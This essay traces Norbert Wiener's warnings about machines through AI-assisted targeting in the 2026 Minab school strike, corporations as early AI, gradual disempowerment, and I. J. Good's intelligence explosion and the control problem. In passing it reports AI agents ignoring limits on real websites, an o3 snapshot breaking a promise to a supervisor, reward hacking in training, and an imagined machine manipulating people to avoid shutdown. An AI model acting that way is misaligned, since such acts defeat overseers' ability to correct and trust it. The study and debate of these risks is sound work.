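Weizenbaum concluded that people should never hand certain decisions to computers, however well computers might make them, because those decisions call for wisdom and compassion. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", called his book moralistic and incoherent. It is hard to say which decisions a ban should cover, and a ban could do harm if a machine would make fairer decisions than the available judges. But Weizenbaum's point about responsibility does not depend on the ban, because people who let a machine decide still have to answer for that choice, even when it was the right one.

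### Maven and the school at Minab

Using computers to select targets became a public issue again in 2026. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage with AI. The present system, from the American software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February.

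That is at least one target every 86 seconds. Spending two hours checking each one that day would have required 84 analysts working around the clock. But officers may have prepared many of the targets months before the war, so the pace of the strikes alone cannot show how carefully anyone checked the targets.

On the opening day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg investigation, gives a toll of at least 123 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

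President Trump publicly blamed Iran for the strike, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). But officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg about a chain of American failures, including flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's headline goes further than the officials did, since they gave AI as only one of the causes and the Pentagon had not released the review.

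Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. His statement was not a finding of the inquiry.

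All these accounts except Trump's could be true at once. The software may have worked as designed but recommended the site from old information, and an officer may then have approved it. The people who maintained the data, built the software and approved the strike could each point to someone else's part in the failure, as the mine's managers and inspectors could. Old images might also have misled an analyst working without AI, so Maven's involvement does not prove that the school would have been safe without it. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

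An investigation into the Iran school strike began in March and included interviews with service members involved, but the military delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. Newsweek wrote that the Pentagon had still not released them on 26 November.

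It is also unclear what part any learning machine played. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

Even if a human made the final decision, that person may not have been free to make a different one. That freedom depended on whether the officer could see how old the images were, how much time there was to look at them, and what happened to officers who said no. The Pentagon has not published records of which recommendations officers rejected that day, or why. Such records would help to show whether officers were exercising judgement or only passing the machine's choices on to the missile crews.

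## Whether corporations are an early form of artificial intelligence

Wiener compared organisations to machines to warn against using people as parts. Several later writers have gone further, arguing that corporations and states were the first artificial intelligences and have been at work for centuries. Some think this shows what could go wrong with AI made of software, while others think it shows that people are worrying about the wrong thing.

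### The case for old, slow AI

*The First Machine Intelligences*, an essay by the American computer scientist Danny Hillis in the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, opens with Wiener's paragraph about cogs and levers. Hillis agrees with Wiener that the first intelligent machines were bureaus and corporations. He describes them as hybrids of people and the technology that lets people coordinate, which in Wiener's day meant telephones and tabulating machines and now means computer networks. Such a hybrid can know more than any one person and make more complicated plans. It can also have goals that nobody gave it, which can lead a company to neglect its shareholders or a charity to drift from its founding principles. Hillis thinks we can say literally, not just as a metaphor, that General Motors is trying to do something, because these goals direct what the organisation does.

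"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) supports him here. A company that raises prices when its costs go up and closes branches when profits fall is steering towards profit, whatever its employees want for themselves. But by that standard a torpedo has a purpose too, so showing that a company has goals does not show that it is intelligent.

In a talk published as *Emergences* (2019), Hillis used a law of Ashby's to argue that no individual can control such an organisation. Under this law, a controller needs at least as many states as the thing it controls. For example, if a company can go wrong in a hundred ways, each needing its own remedy, and its chief executive has ten remedies, at least ninety of the problems will go uncorrected. But one remedy often covers many problems. Stopping a production line deals with a fire, a flood and a jammed machine, and a court can forbid a company to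 dump waste in a river without knowing anything about its advertising. So nobody can control everything a company does, but people may still be able to prevent the few harms that matter most to them.

Hillis argued more persuasively that employees could once ignore a company policy that was unkind or made no sense. Now the policy is often built into the software, so an employee who wants to help a customer cannot. In the pensions office, the sympathetic clerk could not enter a baptismal record because the screen would have no box for one.

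Writers were already comparing corporations to artificial intelligence when Hillis wrote. He had done so himself in *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015), and the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) had called corporations intelligent agents that already share the world with us. Quiet Babylon's blog post *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* borrowed the word "singularity" from writers who use it for the moment when machines begin to improve themselves beyond human understanding.

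In *Dude, you broke the future!*, the novelist Charles Stross (2018) called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He compared them to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips because making them is its only goal. A company may exist to brew beer or sell insurance, but it will go bust if it doesn't make money, so revenue becomes an instrumental goal for every company. Stross's main example was the car industry. Together with oil companies, road builders and insurers, it has reshaped cities and laws around driving, while road accidents kill about one and a quarter million people a year.

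Stross credited regulators with seat belts and crumple zones, but thought they often fail, either because they come to serve the industry they regulate or because they act too slowly. The European Court of Justice did not rule that Uber was a taxi service until the company was eight years old, which was too long a wait for taxi drivers who were losing customers to it.

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) started from Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. Chiang used to wonder why an AI clever enough to do this would never consider whether it should. Then he noticed that corporations show much the same lack of insight. Their managers are capable of insight, but the market does not reward them for using it.

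David Runciman, a historian of political thought, develops the comparison in *The Handover* (2023), which builds on Hobbes's description of the state as an artificial man. States and corporations can do things that no person can, such as borrow money and repay it a century later. Runciman argues that people handed much of their power to these artificial agents long ago, and asks what will happen when the agents work with AI.

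In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies returns to Stafford Beer's cybernetics. Davies coined the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that keeps people affected by a decision from reaching anyone who could change it. In one of his examples, airline staff at Amsterdam's airport put 440 squirrels through a shredder in 1999 because the animals had arrived without the right papers. The staff were following a policy whose writer had presumably not anticipated such a case. The policy operated without any information about the actual result, like the lift door that opens because somebody ordered the lift.

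### Three claims in one comparison

People who compare corporations to AI may be claiming that corporations are AI, that corporations show how control can fail, or that corporations are the real danger and AI is a distraction. These claims need different evidence.

Whether corporations are AI depends partly on how AI is defined. They are artificial, and they solve problems that no individual could, but people do most of the thinking. Someone who reserves the term "AI" for software can still accept everything Hillis reports about how companies behave.

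Chiang made the claim about distraction. He thought the fears of superintelligent AI were sincere but did not reflect a real threat, and that people in Silicon Valley had imagined a devil in their own image. Kuipers also considered the risk from AI very small. Hillis allowed that superintelligent machines might take over some day, but thought people should first learn to control the corporations they already have.

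The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He accepted much of the comparison between corporations and superintelligent AI. Facebook's employees know that people enjoy friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge, and a superintelligent AI could likewise know what people value without having a reason to act on it. But Alexander objected to treating the resemblance as evidence that the danger from AI is imaginary, just as a fusion power plant's resemblance to a star is not evidence that engineers will never build one.

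If anything, the likeness weakens Chiang's argument. If companies do harm because they are good at pursuing the wrong goal, a machine that is better at pursuing a wrong goal should worry him more. His account of where the fear comes from also fits the history poorly. Wiener, a critic of American business, told the story of the monkey's paw in 1949, before there were any Silicon Valley software companies.

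Chiang's one direct argument about AI was that superintelligence is such a vague idea that it could take almost any form, including a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems too abstract for people to understand. The argument about instrumental goals is an answer to this, since even the mathematician would have a use for more computers. Chiang's essay is easier to defend as a piece about business, because someone can agree that Google and Amazon had too much power in 2017 whatever they think about superintelligence.

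### Goals, speed and size

Other people find the comparison reassuring. Companies have pursued their own goals for centuries and the world has become richer, so perhaps superintelligent AI would be no worse. This follows only if whatever has restrained companies would also restrain AI. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers on AI alignment, listed reasons to doubt that it would.

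Companies don't pursue any goal as single-mindedly as the paperclip maximiser does. Stross himself said that they have several agendas at once, including profit, expansion and whatever the person in charge wants. Yudkowsky adds that an executive may pass up a profit for fear of personal legal trouble, and that even a tobacco company consists of people who might object to being turned into paperclips. So the fact that the world has survived companies is poor evidence that it would survive a machine with only one goal. Nor does the paperclip story show that real companies will stop at nothing.

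But Yudkowsky was comparing real companies with an imaginary machine. Today's language models don't obviously pursue a single goal either. Their developers train them on many tasks and, as with the program that ran past the coin, may not know which goals the models have learned.

Companies are also slow. Suppose a decision takes ten steps, each of which depends on the one before and takes a person a day. It would take ten days whether the company has ten employees or ten thousand. A program that needs a minute for each step could make 144 such decisions in a day. A regulator who spends a month on an investigation would fall three decisions behind the company but more than 4,000 behind the program. The record of company law therefore cannot show that the law will keep up with AI. Stross agreed that courts and regulators would do even worse against AI systems that change too fast for them.

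Adding people helps when they can divide the work. Boeing's engineers together design a far better airliner than any one of them could. But Yudkowsky points out that if a company the size of Microsoft had needed to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little better than send its strongest player. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once won a game over the internet against a team open to anyone.

If the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the best idea from ten people will be worth about 131 on average, the best from a hundred about 150, and the best from a thousand about 165. Each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the last. These figures also assume that managers can pick out the best idea, but managers may well reject one that is too good for them to understand.

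Nick Bostrom distinguished superintelligence that comes from thinking faster, from combining many minds, and from thinking better. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* explains that corporations come closest to the second kind, collective superintelligence, but that Bostrom reserved the term for systems much more powerful than any existing human group. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes on his book, suggests that a single fast mind could do anything a comparable group could, except perhaps where the group benefits from its members' different knowledge. It would also save the time that groups spend communicating. So our experience with corporations doesn't show that we have already coped with superintelligence.

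### Copies, colleagues and rivals

A company can copy its rules, as a restaurant chain does, but it can't copy its best employees. It has to find and train new ones, whereas a program can run on as many computers as its owner can afford. A company can't redesign its employees' brains either, and Yudkowsky observes that few companies try even simple ways to improve their judgement, such as internal markets in which staff bet on forecasts.

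In a comment on *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, the writer Gwern adds that organisations face severe diminishing returns, and quotes an average life span of 40 to 50 years for modern corporations. Many of the limits on companies come from the difficulty of coordinating people, so the claim that AI will run into similar limits needs a separate argument.

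The people inside a company can also make it safer. They can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist, and they suffer too if the company poisons a river. Rivals, customers and governments are also made up of people, who think at the same speed as those inside the company. Yudkowsky notes that these outsiders can put pressure on individual managers. A company might benefit from having a rival's chief executive murdered, but the employees who arranged it would risk prison. Anyone who argues that the law will restrain AI because it has restrained companies has to explain whom it would punish when an AI does harm.

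This last difference shrinks if many AI systems have similar abilities, because their owners could use them to check one another. Yudkowsky, however, had in mind a machine that improves itself so fast that a rival project two months behind can never catch up.

Nearly all these differences suggest that a superintelligent machine would be harder to control than a company. They make the comparison less reassuring but corporate failures more instructive. If people struggle to correct a slow organisation whose own members can object, they can hardly expect to correct a fast machine without such members more easily. Still, some corporate failures depend on human motives and may not carry over. For example, regulators sometimes go easy on an industry because they used to work in it, a motive that a program does not have.

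### AI as a social technology

In 2025, the social and cognitive scientists Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans reversed the comparison, arguing in *Science* that large AI models are a kind of social technology, like writing, markets and bureaucracies. Such technologies let people use information that others have gathered. The price of wheat summarizes what thousands of farmers and bakers know about supply and demand, and a tax office summarizes a household in a few boxes on a form. A large model similarly summarizes an enormous collection of text and pictures. All these summaries are useful because they leave things out, but the omissions also cause mistakes.

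On this view, the more useful questions about the models are the ones people learned to ask about printing and markets, such as who profits, whose knowledge gets lost, and which institutions can correct the errors. The same view holds that it is a mistake to ask when the models will become intelligent agents with plans of their own.

This is a good description of a model that answers questions, but it fits less well when developers train a model to carry out long tasks. The o3 snapshot that broke its promise to a supervisor, for example, did more than pass on what people had written. The two descriptions are compatible, because a bureaucracy can both summarize the information in its files and act on it.

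Gopnik, a psychologist, had already challenged Hillis at his 2019 talk. She argued that even if states and corporations are superintelligences with goals of their own, people have been much better able to meet their individual goals since industrialisation, becoming healthier and having fewer accidents. Seth Lloyd, a physicist, answered that life expectancy, nutrition and average height in England fell between 1730 and 1850, as people left the countryside for ninety-hour weeks in factories. Both could be right if most of the gains came later, as workers won votes, unions and factory laws. In that case, the gains depended on workers having some power over industry.

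### Institutions that need people

People influence institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues suggest that institutions' dependence on human labour and thought may do even more to keep them serving people. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

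The economy, the state and culture have all depended on people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent, so companies mostly make what people want. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so rulers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a murderous ideology could last only if enough people survived to spread it.

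If AI does the work, all these reasons weaken. A government that gets its revenue from taxing AI companies needs its citizens' goodwill less, and people without jobs cannot strike. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. The firms that gain business can then spend their growing wealth on changing laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to stop. This can happen without any AI plotting against anyone, and Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

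Wiener thought using people as cogs degraded them. On this theory, being cogs has also protected them, because the machine couldn't run without them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but steer less and less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to obtain necessities. The two can overlap. Suppose the economy grows twentyfold while people's share of its income falls from 100 per cent to 10 per cent. Their income doubles, but if the price of land rises in line with the whole economy, they can afford only a tenth as much land as before. They could buy more of the things machines make cheaply but less of anything scarce, which might include food, because growing it takes land.

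### Everyone, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, accepts that people will stop earning wages but argues that the income would by default go to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies might drive those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. The result would be an extreme concentration of power among a few people.

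The leaders of a few powerful states and companies also seem unlikely to let themselves lose control, especially if truthful AI advisers warned them. The notes therefore rate everyone losing power, in a world that has solved technical alignment, as about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a strong objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but it gives people who own no capital little reason to feel reassured. It also assumes that owners could tell whether companies they no longer understood were serving them. Today's shareholders often receive dividends with only a vague idea of what their companies do, so perhaps future owners could too. But today's shareholders rely on human managers, auditors and courts, and the theory concerns a world in which AI has taken over much of that work as well.

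The same notes argue that handing decisions to AI could be good. People are often selfish and incompetent, and if an AI had better judgement and served their interests, refusing to rely on it might be a grave mistake. So the argument of Kulveit and colleagues applies most clearly to AI that is neither bad enough to seize power nor good enough to trust. That condition may not last, because people could use millions of such systems to improve alignment.

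Matthew Barnett, in a comment on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), asked whether a peaceful loss of relative power would be bad. The aristocracy lost influence in the industrial revolution, and few people regret it. But they lost it to other humans, in a society that still had a use for them if they were willing to work.

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. All their feedback loops reinforce the decline, although people often push back when they see it happening. People also react to what they expect. A sound bank can fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could similarly cause social upheaval before the AI arrives.

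Kulveit and colleagues asked whether people would notice and coordinate, and answered that pressure on one institution weakens the others that might defend it. Jedlička's objection is strongest for the early stages, while employers and governments still need people and a strike can hurt them. But the objection doesn't show that resistance would end well, because a government facing strikes and riots might rely on machines even more.

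### When software fills the posts

Hillis argued in his talk that most large-scale AI serves corporations and states, so we should think of it as the brain of these hybrids and not as a separate creature. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) had imagined that if companies automated even their own management, the economy could come to resemble a strategy game in which players mine resources to build weapons to conquer territory where they can mine more resources.

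Programming is an early example of the change. A company that uses coding agents can copy its best worker immediately and finish in minutes what used to take days. Outsiders are starting to lose the time to respond that they had when companies moved slowly.

The company also becomes better at pursuing whatever it measures. In the discussion after Hillis's talk, the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths considered the common defence that technology companies only do what businesses have always done, but better. He pointed out that businesses' earlier inefficiency may have prevented the harm. If the pensions office rewards its managers for closing cases but its clerks are slow to find grounds for rejection, most applicants still get their pensions. Software that finds a ground for rejection in every file would remove that protection, even if the managers' incentives stayed the same.

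It is less clear what happens to the safeguard of employees who object. The evidence from 2026 mostly concerns agents that ignored limits to finish a task, as Claude did on real websites, whereas employees who object usually resist the goal itself. This evidence does not show whether these agents would refuse a seriously harmful order.

Replacing employees with copies of one AI model changes how often refusals stop an order. In the earlier example, ten people who each had a 5 per cent chance of refusing stopped an order about 40 per cent of the time. Ten copies of a model with the same chance of refusing would stop it only 5 per cent of the time if they always responded alike. But if developers had reliably trained the model to refuse orders of that kind, the copies would stop it every time, which no human staff could promise. That safeguard would depend on the developers, and on whether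 the company could retrain the model or switch to another.

Software can also make it harder to find out who decided what, as with the school at Minab. Davies's accountability sinks used to need a written policy and a clerk who could not change it. An AI agent can replace both, and then there may be no one who remembers why the decision seemed reasonable.

Hillis also thought AI could help individuals by giving them knowledge and computing power that only corporations and states had possessed. A pensioner could have her own agent read the regulations and contest a rejection in minutes. This would restore some of the balance of power if the agent worked for her, but she would probably be renting it from a company.

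## How later writers on AI took up the warning

Hillis took up Wiener's paragraph about cogs and levers, but few other writers on AI have. For nearly fifty years after Wiener died in 1964, most of them ignored all his warnings. When they returned to his work, they mostly used one sentence about purpose.

### A name chosen to avoid Wiener

In the summer of 1956, researchers met at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire to found a new field. According to the proposal, which Mitchell quotes in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, they hoped to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. Cybernetics already covered much of this ground, but John McCarthy, one of the organisers, wanted a different name. He later explained in his review of the essay collection *The Question of Artificial Intelligence* that he thought cybernetics concentrated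 too much on analogue feedback, the kind that moves a gun barrel, and that he did not want to have to either accept Wiener "as a guru" or argue with him.

McCarthy thought the way to make machines intelligent was to program computers, whereas Wiener, McCulloch and Ashby had thought of building special machines. By 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic by manipulating symbols. According to Burck, one of its proofs was shorter than the one in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. This symbolic approach dominated AI for decades.

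None of this answers Wiener's warnings, which were about learning, not analogue equipment. His main example, Samuel's checkers program, ran on a digital computer. But because of the split, the people best placed to test the warnings had little professional reason to read them.

The new field also got the money. McCarthy wrote that American AI would have grown much more slowly if its founders had needed to persuade committees of physicists, psychologists and electrical engineers. Instead, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider argued around 1960 that the military was building large command systems without supporting the science behind them. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered him an office and a budget, and he considered AI relevant to that science. Licklider had been a regular at Wiener's weekly discussion evenings after the war. Wiener had refused military work, so he was unlikely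 to compete for the funds.

AI's break with cybernetics was less complete than McCarthy suggested. Kline (2011), in *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, uses unpublished archives to describe a complex relationship between the fields. Ray Solomonoff, a participant, listed Ashby, Bigelow, McCulloch and Samuel among the people who came to Dartmouth that summer, but not Wiener. Marvin Minsky, another founder, told McCarthy that he had been influenced by McCulloch but not by Wiener. The founders seem to have rejected Wiener more firmly than they rejected cybernetics.

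Symbolic AI also gave people less reason to worry about the djinnee machine. A medical program of the 1970s might contain several hundred rules supplied by doctors, and a worried user could read them. Such a program was a Monkey's Paw machine, and its owners could take the precaution Wiener had recommended by examining its rules before letting it make decisions.

Wiener's fears continued to circulate without his name. Burck's 1964 feature discusses mass unemployment, machines that outwit people, and people who let machines decide for them, but never mentions Wiener. On the last of these fears, Burck cites two academics in Washington state, David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who worried that computers would help people escape responsibility. Burck replied that competition would prevent this, because a company that left its judgement to a machine would be vulnerable to smarter rivals. His argument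 fails once the machine judges better than people, or nearly as well and much more cheaply, because competition then favours the company that hands over its decisions.

Learning eventually returned to the centre of AI. *On AI vs/as cybernetics* quotes the computer scientist Michael Jordan, who said in 2018 that Wiener's intellectual agenda, with its ties to statistics, pattern recognition and control theory, had come to dominate the field under McCarthy's term, "artificial intelligence".

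### Good's docile machine

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, has had much more influence than Wiener on how people think about superintelligence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could in turn design even better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

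Whether an intelligence explosion would follow depends on how hard each improvement is, though Good wrote that it "unquestionably" would. If the first machine takes a year to design its successor, each new machine works twice as fast as the last, and the design problems stay equally hard, then the second machine takes six months and the third takes three. The total never exceeds two years, however many redesigns there are. But if each problem is twice as hard as the one before, the extra speed only offsets the difficulty, and every redesign takes a year.

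The proviso is odd because people would have to get advice on controlling the machine from the machine itself. A docile machine would give them a plan that works, but one that was not docile could give them a plan that looked just as good. The advice is useful if people can check a plan they could not have invented, as they can often check a proof they could not have found. Otherwise they have to know already that the machine is docile, and the plan was mostly meant to give them that assurance.

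Gizmodo notes that people who quote this passage often leave out the proviso. They also leave out Good's opening sentence, which says that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. Good therefore saw promise in the machine as well as danger. He valued it at perhaps a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain". In a 1998 autobiographical note, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" in his opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction".

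Good probably did not get the idea from Wiener. The 1965 paper has more than a hundred references, none of them to Wiener, and for the intelligence explosion Good cites only three earlier pieces of his own. One of these is *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), based on a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958, a year before the lecture that became Wiener's 1960 article. In it, Good already describes the explosion and says that the important thing will be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". He also reports Wiener's claim that McCulloch and Pitts had based their model of nerve cells on Wiener's unpublished work, which shows that the two men had talked. Good could have read Wiener's earlier books, but nothing in either paper suggests that he took the warning from them.

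The two arguments also differ in how capable a machine must be to be dangerous. Wiener's djinnee only has to learn, and to act before anyone understands what it has learned. It does not need to be cleverer than people in general, whereas Good's machine is dangerous because it surpasses everybody at everything.

The difference affects what Wiener and Good said about turning machines off. Wiener doubted that people would know when to do so. In 1970 Good imagined a machine that stops people from turning it off. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser's history of early ideas about AI risk, quotes the passage. The machine recommends well-paid older men as its operators because they are not afraid of losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots and has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks". Good concluded that people must watch the machine's motivation, as they should with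 politicians.

### How Wiener came back

Muehlhauser led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded, at the time. His timeline runs from Samuel Butler in 1863 to 1993. It has three entries for ideas of Good's and four for works of fiction, but none for Wiener. Muehlhauser traces the idea that a machine might obey its orders with terrible results to a 1947 story by Jack Williamson, in which robots told to guard people from harm lobotomise those who resist. Wiener made much the same point two years later with the story of the monkey's paw. Muehlhauser said that one use of such a history was to show how often people reach these conclusions independently. Good and Wiener probably did so.

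In May 2013, the *New York Times* published parts of Wiener's lost 1949 essay with Markoff's article, and its comments on work interested at least some readers. The blog post *More On Robots And Humans* (2013) highlighted his forecast that the routine factory worker might not be "worth hiring at any price".

A contributor to LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, studied Wiener for a MIRI project on whether anyone can know in advance what to do about AI. The contributor compared passages from the 1960 article with essays by Yudkowsky on how hard it is to make a wish safely, and found a strong overlap. A companion post, *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, looked at his predictions about jobs and what he did about them.

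Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the "control problem" its present meaning. Bostrom compared it to an owner hiring a builder who has interests of his own. Owners can usually learn something from watching a builder at work, but a machine with different goals might behave well until it was strong enough not to need to. Bostrom therefore divided the remedies into those that limit what the machine can do and those that shape its goals. Like Good, he worried that a machine would outwit its overseers, whereas Wiener worried that the overseers would react too late. Bostrom wrote that AI's pioneers had mostly given no thought to risk, but in an endnote he named Wiener as an exception and quoted his sentence about the purpose we really desire.

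Stuart Russell did the most to make Wiener's sentence about "the purpose put into the machine" famous. In a 2014 comment for Edge, he illustrated its point with the stories of King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he called Wiener's article "prescient but little-known" and presented the sentence as the article's main point. He also used the phrase as the title of an essay that year, "The Purpose Put into the Machine".

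That essay appeared in *Possible Minds* (2019), for which the literary agent John Brockman asked 25 people to consider AI in the light of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. They disagreed about what Wiener had got right. Russell thought it was purpose and Hillis thought it was organisations. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought the trouble was already here, in insecure software and companies that exploit personal data. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) quoted Wiener's sentence to a wide audience.

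### What the quotation leaves out

In a small sample of prominent works, Bostrom, Russell, Christian and Wikipedia's article on AI alignment all quote Wiener's sentence about purpose. None of them develops his claim that armies and corporations are machines, or his account of people who use a machine to avoid blame. The sample only partly supports the conclusion that writers on AI kept the sentence and dropped organisations, war and responsibility. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of work on existential safety, traces the intelligence explosion to Good's 1965 paper, although Good had described it in his 1958 lecture.

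Later writers did not drop the subject of war so completely. The 2013 forum post quotes Wiener's passage on the war game, and Russell has campaigned for years against autonomous weapons. Other people preserved the rest of the warning. Hillis took up what Wiener said about organisations. Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, presents him as having seen early that computers would raise large social and ethical questions, and scholars of computer ethics often treat Wiener as a founder of their subject. Readers who worried about superintelligence took up the sentence about purpose.

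Their choice makes sense, because a researcher can turn a mismatch between two purposes into mathematics or an experiment, as Russell did, but can't do much of that with a complaint about cowardly officials.

Still, the choice has a drawback, because the sentence is advice to "us" to make sure of what we desire, and it doesn't specify who we are. Suppose an army builds a machine that picks targets exactly as its generals wish. Judged by the sentence alone, the generals have succeeded, even if they wish for something monstrous. Making a machine match its owner's wishes more closely does nothing about the people Wiener feared most in 1954, who would use machines to control others.

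### Pinker and Lloyd

Two contributors to *Possible Minds* argued that Wiener's fears, or those of his successors, were exaggerated. Steven Pinker admired Wiener for explaining life and mind in terms of information and feedback, but thought that a society's freedom depends more on its ideas and norms than on its technology. Police states have managed with informers and card files, while democracies have acquired far better surveillance technology without becoming police states. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a governing machine would produce tyranny by itself, but Wiener did not think so in 1954. The argument is less reassuring if norms depend partly on officials who refuse to break them, and software replaces those officials.

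Pinker also argued that engineers develop technology gradually, test it before use and keep improving its safety. This is the main reason flying is so safe, but engineers learned much of what they know from crashes. Wiener worried most about cases where the first failure would be disastrous, such as nuclear war, and about dangers that nobody would recognise in a test. Recent experience supports both men to some extent. Anthropic's checks caught the reward hacking in Mythos Preview during training, but some of Claude's unauthorised actions on real websites happened during the company's own evaluations.

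Seth Lloyd criticizes Wiener's predictions more directly in an essay adapted for Slate as *Norbert Wiener's Human Use of Human Beings is more relevant than ever*. Lloyd credits him with seeing that complex systems run on information, but calls the application of cybernetics to society an almost complete failure. Wiener expected artificial limbs controlled by nerve signals to arrive soon, but they were still in their early stages seventy years later. He also failed to foresee how cheap and powerful computers would become. Lloyd concludes that we should take predictions of runaway machine intelligence "with a grain of salt".

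These mistakes went in both directions. Wiener was too optimistic about artificial limbs, but he underestimated computers. The fact that past experts underestimated computers is a reason to be less certain about the future, but not a particular reason to expect machines to be weaker than people now predict.

Lloyd also argued that no exponential growth lasts forever, and that the clock speed of chips had stopped rising about fifteen years earlier because the chips were starting to melt. Nor, in Lloyd's view, does more processing power automatically bring better software. Machines that learn need many examples and often a teacher, so Lloyd thought education was "as hard and slow for computers as it is for teenagers", and that machines would not rapidly improve themselves.

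The first point is right, but growth can continue for a long time before it stops, and Lloyd himself expected raw computing power to match the brain's within a few decades. The comparison with teenagers leaves out copying. Every teenager has to be taught separately, but once one machine has been taught, it can be copied a million times. The progress of coding agents and the mathematical results of 2026 count against Lloyd's claim that software and learning would hold machines back, though they do not prove that an intelligence explosion will happen.

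### Was Wiener a failed alarmist?

Freethink's article, reprinted from Pessimists Archive, calls Wiener the original AI alarmist and says that his prophecies, like Butler's, did not come true. It treats "cybernetics" as Wiener's word for AI, though McCarthy would have objected to equating the two. The charge deserves a serious answer, because predictions of disaster should be checked. Here are some forecasts with dates attached, by Wiener and his contemporaries.

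| Forecast | Made | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon: a computer will be world chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Wiener, reporting his friends' view: chess machines will reach master class | 1964 | 1974–1989 | Belle became a US master in 1983 |
| Wiener: automation will cause worse unemployment than the 1930s | 1950 | 1960–1970 | The US rate peaked at about 7 per cent |
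| Good: an ultraintelligent machine will probably exist | 1965 | 2000 | There was none |

The chess forecast was good, and much better than Simon's. Wiener's friends also expected people to lose interest in chess once machines mastered it, but they were wrong about that.

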